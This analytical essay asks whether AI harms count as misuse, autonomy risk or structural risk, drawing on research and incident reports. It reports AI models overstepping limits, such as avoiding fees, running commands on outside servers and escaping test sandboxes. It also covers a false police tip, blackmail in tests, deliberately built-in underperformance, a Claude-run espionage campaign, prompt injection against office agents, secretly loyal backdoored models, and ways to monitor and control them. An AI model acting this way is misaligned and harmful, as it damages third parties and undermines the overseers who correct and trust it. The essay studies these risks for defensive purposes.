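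The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis, recommended crimes or gave dangerous medical advice. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because the researchers had picked the eight questions for their interesting results. An answer counted only if another language model judged it both harmful and coherent, so gibberish did not inflate the rates.

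Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, neither of which became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class.

The teaching version rules out the simplest explanation, that learning to write bad code is enough to corrupt a model. If that were true, both sets of insecure code should have done it. The code was the same, but the request and the intention it implied were different. A locksmith can honestly show students a faulty lock, but not fit it to a customer's front door without telling them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the original hypothesis was that the teaching examples make sense without assuming malice on the assistant's part, whereas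 the others do not.

This is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues had in mind. It suggests that the intention implied by a text affects the result of training, and that the effect can spread far beyond the text's subject. It gives no direct evidence that the model has intentions.

Later work suggests that the finding is narrower than it first appeared, but also harder to dismiss. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. Only two, both very large, became misaligned in each of two training runs. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

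Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that the misalignment comes from too much training and can be avoided. But they compared insecure code only with secure code, so they did not test whether implied intention affects whether a model becomes misaligned.

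Dubiński and colleagues returned to the teaching examples, using the newer GPT-4.1. The model again gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers worded the questions like the training requests, with a remark about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wording. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, at 0.3%. The innocent purpose in the training requests seems to have confined GPT-4.1's bad behaviour to certain settings without removing it.

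They found a similar pattern when they mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 25%. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have judged this model safe.

Nadaf's results are less favourable to the original comparison. In a much smaller model, the first step of training on insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version did. By the end of training the difference in behaviour had disappeared, with models trained on insecure code giving misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8%. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about the models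 they tested, but it may not hold for language models in general.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Other work, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), suggests that behaving badly in general is a more stable result of training than behaving badly in one area. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three groups of explanations, based on a harmful character already latent in the model, the intentions that the data implies, and properties of the training process. It concludes that the question remains open.

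The insecure-code models show a tendency that nobody put into the examples, but not necessarily a goal. A model that praises a dictator when answering a question isn't necessarily working to install one. In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, a model's behavior came closer to action. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model, which was trained in real coding environments, began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

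### Working around restrictions

Those models had all been through experiments meant to study misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers models the company was testing or using for its own work. It describes Claude running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

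The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms in general.

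The tip never reached an investigator because it was marked as spam in the website's records. Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the two-month delay. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. If Anthropic is right, the model submitted the tip by mistake, but a false witness statement can waste a detective's time whatever the intent behind it.

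Most of the other cases follow a clearer pattern, which Anthropic calls "persistence". The term means that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In one case, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee during a researcher's statistics project. In another, a model could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, and ended up running commands on the university's server.

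This is close to what James described. When the agents met an obstacle, they changed their method but kept the goal a person had given them. The researcher wanted the statistics, but presumably did not want Claude to avoid the fee. We can explain what happened without supposing that Claude had a goal of its own, so these cases are good examples of autonomy as the choice of means. The police tip fits this pattern badly, because the model had not met an obstacle.

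### Does it all come back to human error?

One reply is that each of these cases resulted from somebody's mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test and says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out." Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have occurred if the partner that built the tests had isolated them properly. The police tip might not have happened either if the instructions had mentioned forms.

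Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, gives more evidence for this reply. The company searched the records of its recent internal tests. In tests that ran inside its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several places where people had set up the boundary wrongly and models had used the gap.

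But people sometimes leave the gap deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer allows such access as standard, but calling the old practice an error of judgement would stretch "error" to cover any decision to give an agent access that it later abused.

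The set-up also cannot explain why different models behave differently in it. Anthropic built an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, an exercise that could not be solved inside the permitted area, and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, the comparison works like the one between the two sets of insecure code, because the researchers changed only the model and the behaviour changed with it.

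A defender of the reply can point to training instead, since people trained all of these models. Sometimes that will identify a real error. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, a developer who trains a model for too long has made an avoidable mistake. In other cases it is hard to find anyone who did something wrong. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single cause.

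Claude attempted blackmail in some earlier tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on survival. Although people wrote that text, writing a novel about a murderous computer is not an engineering error.

Even a careful check of the training data may not prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. An engineer who read those sequences would have seen nothing objectionable. The published result gives developers some reason to ask where their data came from, but before then it would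 have been unfair to call the outcome anyone's error.

Even if somebody traced every case to a human mistake, that would explain how the system came to behave as it does, but would not settle whether it chose the means. Border collies herd because breeders selected dogs that did. If a collie drives a group of toddlers into the corner of a garden, its behaviour comes from that breeding, but nobody told it to herd the children, and it picked its own path round them. People's behaviour has a history too, and a thief who grew up among thieves still decides which house to rob.

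The comparison with people has limits. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone whose character was designed by another person could be fully responsible for their actions, and design shapes an AI system more than any upbringing shapes a person. This makes it harder to attribute moral autonomy to AI systems, and perhaps complicates the legal treatment of systems without intentions. It does not affect whether a system chooses its own means, which depends on what the system does with its options, not on how it acquired the tendency to do it.

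An AI system is not acting on its own when a person who shaped its behavior wanted the result. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it built in measures to make the model less effective at some kinds of AI research, and stated in the model's documentation that users would not see them at work. Breunig calls this a terrible decision, and Anthropic reversed it after criticism. A researcher whose project suffered might well have suspected the model of sabotage, but the developer had chosen the poor performance in advance. The researcher would have had to read the documentation to learn this, because nothing in the work itself would have revealed it.

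## Cases that fit both categories, and proposals to replace them

In some cases a person supplies the intention and an AI system makes many of the choices, so people can disagree about the label even when they agree on the facts. Four such cases are a good trial for the two categories:

- Spies choose the targets and leave most of the work to an AI agent.
- An attacker takes over an agent that belongs to someone else.
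- A faction secretly builds a model to serve its own interests.
- A person releases an agent with a destructive goal and then loses control of it.

The spying happened in 2025, and a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 comes close to the takeover. The secretly loyal model and the runaway agent are hypothetical.

### Spies who left the work to Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

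People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It also estimates that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In its shorter summary, Anthropic credits AI with 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". That is a bigger claim, because the campaign also included choosing the targets and building the attack software.

The full report gives times for two stages. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the working time in these stages. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so it may have missed planning the group did elsewhere.

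In those few minutes, though, people approved the break-ins and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. They were responsible for the operation even though they did little of the work, just as a general is responsible for a raid that took ten minutes to approve.

Under the definitions used so far, this is only misuse, because people intended the harm, and autonomy risk requires that no developer or user intended it. The classification doesn't depend on how much of the work Claude did.

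The classification is more mixed under Shah and colleagues' definitions. The operators split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive security testing. They committed misuse, but Claude lacked the context and may only have made what Shah and colleagues call a mistake.

The misuse label was useful here because it directed attention to the people holding the accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its software for flagging malicious activity, which could catch other users with similar plans.

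### The victim's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, uses the company's incident report to describe how the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, in one case by inviting an engineer to a fake job interview. On 20 October they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) calls the tool a "springboard" to the credentials they needed. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

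In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He argues that every other step was familiar and needed no AI model. Security experts have long asked what hackers can do with AI, but few have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies already use.

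The theft is plainly misuse. Binance says the attackers used the tool, and its account doesn't describe the tool making any choices. The tool may have had no autonomy at all, so calling this a hijacked agent would go too far.

A clearer example of hijacking would be an office agent that reads a company's incoming email and can send files. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward anything valuable. The agent obeys, works out that the payroll records are valuable, and sends them.

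The attacker intended the harm and used an AI system to cause it, so this is misuse. But it also seems to meet the definition of autonomy risk, which requires only that no developer or user intended the harm. The agent chose which files to send, its developer wanted no theft, and the company using it just wanted its email sorted. Giving the agent instructions arguably didn't make the attacker a user, just as tricking a bank clerk into transferring money doesn't make a caller the clerk's employer.

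Shah and colleagues' wording has a similar gap. They define misuse in one place by what "the user" instructs the system to do, and in another by what "a human" deliberately does with it. Only the second wording clearly covers the attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) sorts threats by whether someone intended them, so the hijacking counts as intentional, but it also uses "misuse" for unintentional cases, such as a patient relying on a model's mistaken medical advice.

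The simplest repair is to change the definition of autonomy risk to require that no person intended the harm, not just that no developer or user did. The hijacked office agent would then count only as misuse.

### A model with a secret loyalty

*AI Integrity* (2026) divides the subversion of AI models into three types: ideological bias, backdoors that make a model misbehave when given a trigger phrase, and "sophisticated secret loyalties". Researchers have already built experimental models with such loyalties, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes these loyalties as a possible aid to coups.

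Suppose a few engineers at an AI company secretly train its model to favour a political party. A ministry later uses the model to help draft policies, and the model covertly sabotages those that would hurt the party. The engineers instilled the loyalty, but the model works out for itself which policies to sabotage and how.

The engineers wanted this kind of harm, so it is misuse. But to the ministry it looks just like autonomy risk, because an assistant is working against its users and none of them asked it to.

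Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the label depends on who counts as the developer. If the engineers went behind the company's back, the model is knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, so it is misaligned. If the chief executive ordered the training, the case is neither misuse nor misalignment, like that of the military laboratory that blacked out a neighbouring country. The model might behave identically in both versions, though. If misuse is instead defined as harm that any person intended, both versions are misuse.

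The case is harder to classify if the model is still spoiling policies after the engineers have retired and the party has dissolved. A landmine can also kill someone decades after a war, but it only ever does one thing, whereas the model keeps making decisions about laws that the engineers never imagined. At some point it becomes hard to say that the engineers intended the result.

The ministry is also unlikely to know which label applies when it needs to. Officials who catch the model spoiling policies can't tell from its behaviour whether somebody trained it to do so or the tendency arose by itself. They should stop using the model in either case. The label becomes useful once investigators know where the loyalty came from, because engineers who trained it in deliberately might do the same with the next model.

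### A destructive agent that nobody can stop

Grey and Segerie mention that misuse could lead to misalignment. Suppose a man tells an agent to ruin a rival's business. The agent destroys the rival's records, but it also copies itself to computers the man can't reach and goes on to attack a hospital that uses the same supplier as the rival. He tries to stop it and fails.

The damage to the rival is misuse, and the damage to the hospital is autonomy risk if the agent chose the target and the man didn't want it. The categories can stay separate even though one case contains both, as with the burglar who crashes the getaway car.

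The case is harder to classify if the man's instruction was vague. Suppose he told the agent to do as much damage as it could. He never thought about hospitals, but an attack on one is the sort of thing he asked for. The attack is misuse if we say that he intended damage, but autonomy risk if we say that he intended to hurt people he hated, even though the facts are the same.

Most people would probably call this case misuse. Someone who sets fire to a dry forest is still responsible if the fire burns a different village from the one they intended. We could count any harm of the kind a person asked for as intended, but we would still have to decide how broadly to define each kind.

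| Case | Exclusive | Exhaustive | Unchanged by redescription | Useful for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spying campaign** | Yes: misuse only | Yes | Yes, as long as intention decides the label and not the share of the work | Yes: it points to the account holders |
| **Hijacked agent** | No: the attacker is neither developer nor user, so both definitions apply | Yes | No: the label changes if the attacker counts as a user | Partly: the attacker may be out of reach, but the agent's owner is not |
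| **Secretly loyal model** | No, unless the faction counts as the developer | Yes | No: the label depends on who counts as the developer | Only once someone knows where the loyalty came from |
| **Runaway agent** | Yes, if each harm gets its own label | Yes | No: the label depends on how broadly we describe the person's aim | Partly: it says little about how to stop an agent that nobody controls |

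Requiring that no person intended the harm would remove both overlaps between the categories. The labels for the hijacked agent and the loyal model would also no longer depend on who counts as a user or developer. The requirement would not help with the runaway agent, where the difficulty is deciding what the man intended.

The categories cover all four cases because each case starts with somebody who wants to do harm. The best-known critics of the categories are more interested in disasters that nobody wants.

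### People who get what they want at others' expense

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. Bob suspects that if people keep buying these systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, just as people who run companies use petrol vehicles even when they expect climate change to be a catastrophe.

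Eventually the systems, whose only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, devote all the universe's resources to those businesses. The resulting future has no value except by the systems' own goals.

Grace considers three labels for this outcome. It satisfies the AI systems' strange values, which suggests misalignment, but Bob knowingly chose it, which suggests misuse. It could also be an accident by the legislators or developers who left such a decision to people like Bob. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and that it may not make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange exception.

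The point about joint causes is right, and it resembles the earlier fraud example, in which each extra crime needed both a motive and a tool. But it does not show that Bob's case is misuse. Bob wants a good business and accepts the worthless future as a known side effect, which is different from intending it. Similarly, people who drive to work while worrying about the climate are not misusing their cars. Bob's case is autonomy risk, because the AI systems' choices bring about the outcome and no person intends it.

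That label would still be a poor guide to what to do. It suggests that engineers should correct the systems' goals, which would help, but it leaves out why so many people bought systems they distrusted. The risk is also structural, because Bob's refusal to buy a system would make almost no difference if his competitors still bought theirs.

The categories fail more clearly if the AI systems in the story have no goals of their own and do exactly what each owner asks, but the requests together still use up everything worth having. Nobody intends this loss and no AI system chooses it, so it is neither misuse nor autonomy risk. The two categories therefore don't cover every case.

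Grace does not propose new categories. The closest thing to a replacement would be to list everyone whose choices contributed to an outcome, along with what they wanted. This would handle redescription better than a single label does, because a new point of view would add an entry to the list without overturning a verdict. The list would also cover every case, but people using it would still have to decide where to start. For the spying campaign, a government would have to choose whether to deal first with the spies, Claude, Anthropic or whoever ran security at the organisations the spies broke into.

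### Negligence and structure

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to the labels. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks the large majority of this risk is structural, as with climate change. In this view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some chance of it for a large personal benefit.

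Krueger thinks "misuse" is the wrong word for this because it suggests a supervillain. Krueger also rejects "accident", because it makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better.

Someone who causes harm without wanting to may know that it will happen, know that it might, or fail to notice what any careful person would have noticed. Krueger makes this point with a slide on legal ideas of culpability. The "accident" category would include Bob and a careless programmer, together with someone who could not have known anything was wrong.

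The Binance theft also has a structural side, although it began with criminals. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview has infected a work computer has a reason not to report it, because that would reveal that they were looking for another job. Segal does not know whether this happened at Binance. But the incentive exists at any company that attackers target in this way, and someone who classified the theft as misuse might never look for it.

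Krueger posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, and several of them disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's scheme, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" sounds like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

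One commenter wrote that people who work in road safety are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Someone else proposed "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was about other people.

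Choosing a different word can solve much of this. Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would usually be better than "accident". Neither "unintentional" nor "autonomy risk" implies that everyone was careful. In a later clarification, Krueger wrote that the main problem was presenting accident and misuse as the only two options.

Adding structural risk does help with that, because it covers the altered version of Bob's story and the fishing crews who emptied their bay without meaning to. But it makes the categories less exclusive, since, as Krueger acknowledges, a structural risk can involve an AI system that is out of control. Competition might lead a company to release a system before it is safe, and the system might then choose to do something terrible.

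The structural label also depends on whether we consider one event or many. The spies could have called off their campaign in 2025, so that campaign was not structural. If they had, another group might well have run a similar one, so the risk of such campaigns could be structural. Replacing the old categories with "structural" alone would therefore make classification depend more on how a case is described. It is more useful to ask about incentives as an additional question, after identifying who, if anyone, wanted the harm.

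### Whether anybody wanted the catastrophe

Byrnes was willing to give up the word "accident" but not the distinction behind it. If an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks) kills everyone, Byrnes wants to be able to say whether the people who switched it on wanted that. One reason is that newcomers tend to assume they did, because a villain with a powerful weapon is easier to believe in than a machine nobody can control. Byrnes complained of having to correct this assumption repeatedly.

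One good reason to keep the distinction is that someone who thinks every AI catastrophe requires a malicious person will also think that keeping AI away from malicious people is enough to prevent one.

Byrnes later agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are not a good pair. In Byrnes's example, two countries at war each use an AGI to help them win, and everybody dies in the crossfire. Both systems did what their generals wanted, so neither behaved in an unintended way. But the generals were not necessarily bad actors, so Byrnes would not call it misuse either.

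Byrnes still thought there was a "pretty solid" difference between a system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does something they never wanted. Krueger was less sure. It would be odd to say that the designers in the war example intended human extinction, and Krueger suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications. The man who told his agent to do as much damage as possible had an incomplete intention of this kind, because he didn't specify what it should damage.

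Bensinger defended the distinction by sorting mixed cases according to whether the developers intended the terrible thing that the AGI did. If someone tries to become a dictator but cannot control the AI, the result counts as an accident, because what people want from an AI doesn't matter if they are "completely unable to achieve that goal". The catastrophe would unfold in much the same way as one that started with good intentions.

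Taken literally, the rule misclassifies the spying campaign as an accident, because Anthropic, which developed Claude, did not intend any spying. Bensinger was presumably thinking of people who build an AGI and then use it themselves. We can adapt the rule by asking about the intentions of whoever is directing the system.

The spying campaign is then misuse, because the operators approved the important steps and got some of the data they wanted. The hijacked office agent is misuse as long as it does what the attacker wants. If it went on to delete payroll records the attacker hoped to sell, the deletion would be an accident. The secretly loyal model is misuse while it serves the faction and an accident if it turns against them.

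Bensinger's rule should depend on whether people get what they wanted, not on whether they keep control. As it stands, the rule seems to make the runaway agent an accident, because the man lost control, as the would-be dictator did. But a dictator needs control in order to rule, while this man wanted to damage his rival's business, which is ruined whether or not he can call the agent back. Under the revised rule, the damage to the rival is misuse and the damage to the hospital is an accident, which is the same answer we get by labelling each harm separately.

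Bensinger's rule overlaps less than the original categories, because it puts each mixed case in only one category. But it is less useful before the event, because a company deciding whether to sell its system to a would-be dictator can't know which label will apply. Two would-be dictators could have identical plans, but if only one's system obeyed, that case would be misuse and the other would be an accident. Whether the system obeyed is a real difference between the cases, so the rule does not fail the test of redescription.

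### Misaligned coalitions

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems change from tools to agents, people can misuse them by telling them to do something on their own, and most of what follows looks the same as if the system had decided to do it. Only the start differs, and Ngo doubts that threats are best divided by how they start. Ngo also argues that many technical safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment.

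The 2025 spying campaign fits this description quite well. After people chose a target, Claude explored the systems, found weaknesses and sorted the stolen data with little help. But people came back to approve the attack and the data theft.

Ngo argues that, for governance, who commits a misuse matters more than the fact that it is misuse. Ngo points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people often discuss them as something terrorists might make with an openly released model. The misuse label could support opposite policies, depending on the actor. A government worried about terrorists might want fewer open models, while one worried about a hostile state might want more, because that state will have powerful AI anyway and open models help with defence.

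The same applies to misalignment. A misaligned system might be running on one server in the Bahamas, serving a million customers for a company, or in use throughout a major military. These are very different threats, even if the fault in the system is the same.

Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to take power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and corporations that break the law. Ngo thinks that we usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge, and that even the group's members may not know. The group's size matters more. Small groups are dangerous when many people have powerful AI, and large groups are dangerous when only a few people have it. Ngo worries that people will divide into camps over which danger is worse, possibly along party lines in the United States, and wants a concept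 that covers both dangers.

The idea works best for the secretly loyal model. The faction and the model are trying to gain power together, and officials can call them a misaligned coalition without finding out who counts as the developer or how much the model decides for itself. The label would still apply after the engineers retired, as long as the model kept trying to put their allies in power.

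It fits other cases less well. The thieves who robbed Binance wanted money, which is not quite the same as power, and there is no evidence that the AI tool was their ally. Claude took part in the spying campaign after the operators told it that the work was defensive, so it was more a dupe than a member of the group. The man with the runaway agent wanted revenge. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a safety test, there was no coalition and no attempt to take power.

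So the category of misaligned coalitions covers fewer cases than the original categories, although this may be acceptable if the aim is only to prevent the largest catastrophes. Whether a case counts as "illegitimate" also depends on who is describing it, so the new category is no better than the original ones in this respect. A government that sponsors spies probably regards spying as a normal part of its work, and people planning a coup often say that the existing government is the illegitimate one.

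Knowing who is in charge also matters in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its operators want is less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to a dictator. They think some forms of alignment could in principle avoid this problem. Where this problem does arise, making the AI more obedient would weaken a coalition led by the AI but strengthen one led by people, and using a single label for both would hide that tradeoff.

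Ngo is right that policies should depend on who the actors are, but this does not require giving up the old categories. A government can call both a terrorist's weapon and an army's weapon misuse and still have a different policy for each.

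## Threat models and safeguards

The distinction between misuse and autonomy risk fits some mixed cases poorly, but it may still help people choose defences. This requires a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and where somebody could stop it. Shah and colleagues drew up their risk areas for this purpose, aiming to group dangers that similar safeguards would reduce rather than dangers that share a subject, such as cyberattacks. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment.

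The developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of hostile users' reach. It first tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. If so, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit access to vetted customers, watch for suspicious use and guard the weights against theft. It can also help protect the likely victims, for example by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly.

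Vetting customers doesn't protect against a hostile AI system. The developer first tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals, which is hard when the model's work is too advanced for people to check. Shah and colleagues suggest having two copies of the model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In case this training fails, they would also have the developer treat the model like an employee it doesn't trust, giving it access only to what it needs and checking what it does.

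The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate lists of safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model. The first includes identity checks and bans, and the second includes human approval of actions and limits on internet access. But OpenAI adds that some of the measures against malicious users, including monitoring, would also limit what a misaligned model could do.

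### Where the technical work overlaps

Ngo's case for replacing both categories with misaligned coalitions rests partly on overlaps of this kind. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo pairs up technical problems that call for similar work:

- Monitoring users and monitoring AI behaviour. Both need much the same infrastructure.
- Finding backdoors and finding deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well until it switches to a different plan, much as a model with a backdoor behaves well until it meets the trigger. Either way, researchers are looking for inputs that would abruptly change what the model does.
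- Stopping jailbreaks and stopping harmful messages between AI systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training should prevent. Usually a person writes it, but another AI system could send one too, perhaps concealed in ordinary text.

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began to monitor its models more closely during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, which are worrying whether the idea came from a person or the model.

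The monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company has a good reason not to build two systems. However, OpenAI built this one for its own research, where its staff are the users. Monitoring millions of outside users might require looking for different things.

OpenAI's headings may reflect the same overlap, though they are weak evidence of how its engineers divide their work. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, has separate headings for cyber abuse and for alignment and monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, has a single heading on protecting released models against misuse and misalignment.

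Developers can also test the two kinds of safeguard in similar ways. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) tests defences against misuse by posing as a malicious customer and trying to get dangerous help from the model. For defences against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose that the red team instruct or retrain the model to attempt harm and see how far it gets.

The overlap has limits. An AI monitor watching a hostile user has no particular reason to help the user, but Shah and colleagues warn that a monitor watching a misaligned model could be misaligned too, and might deliberately withhold what it sees. They also caution against training a model on what its monitor catches, because the model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

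Someone has to plant a backdoor, so investigators can ask who had access to the training data. Deceptive alignment, by contrast, arises without anyone planting it, and its trigger may be as general as signs that the model is not being monitored.

Safeguards against misuse also depend more on what other companies do. Shah and colleagues point out that if one developer protects its model and another doesn't, an attacker can switch to the unprotected one. But a company that restrains its own misaligned agent is safer from that agent even if its competitors are careless.

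### Three ways to leak the same files

Suppose an engineering firm has an agent that can read its files and send email. One afternoon the agent sends confidential drawings of a new pump to an outside address. There are several possible explanations:

- An engineer who is about to join a competitor asked the agent to send them.
- The agent was summarising a supplier's brochure, which contained hidden instructions to send them.
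- An engineer wanted a quick price from a factory, and the agent judged that the factory would reply sooner if it had the full drawings.

The cases of the dishonest engineer and the brochure's author are misuse because both wanted to steal the drawings. In the last case, nobody at the firm or the factory intended any harm, so it is an example of autonomy risk.

| Safeguard | The user asked | A document contained instructions | The agent thought it useful |
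|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited permissions** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Logging** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Review of outgoing files by a second person** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Identity checks on users** | Yes | No | No |
| **Screening of incoming documents** | No | Yes | No |
| **Training the agent to want what its user wants** | No | Partly | Yes |

Limited permissions help whether an agent is misused or causes harm on its own, because an agent that can't open the drawings for a pump can't leak them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, gives some support for this. Criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other agents have caused harm by mistake or through actions nobody intended, which was possible because they had tools for irreversible actions such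 as sending emails and changing databases. The drawback is that an agent without access to the drawings can't use them for honest work on the pump.

Logging doesn't stop the email, but it helps the firm work out afterwards what happened. The review has to involve someone other than the user. Shah and colleagues suggest training agents to check with their user before any important, irreversible action. Such a check would probably have kept the drawings from the factory, and perhaps from the brochure's author, but the dishonest engineer would have said yes.

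The other safeguards are narrower. An identity check can trace a request to the dishonest engineer, but not to the author of the brochure, who never logs in. Screening documents for hidden instructions can help only in the brochure case. An agent whose goals exactly matched its user's would not have sent the drawings to the factory. It would also have ignored the brochure's instructions if it could tell that its user hadn't written them, but people who write such instructions try to hide this. It would still have done what the dishonest engineer asked.

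Longer tasks make the shared safeguards more important. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, such as one for instructions on making an illegal weapon, and much less well when the harm comes from a long series of actions. The dishonest engineer could ask the agent to collect the drawings on Monday, compress the folder on Tuesday and send it to "a contractor" on Wednesday. A rule against emailing drawings to outsiders would still stop the last step.

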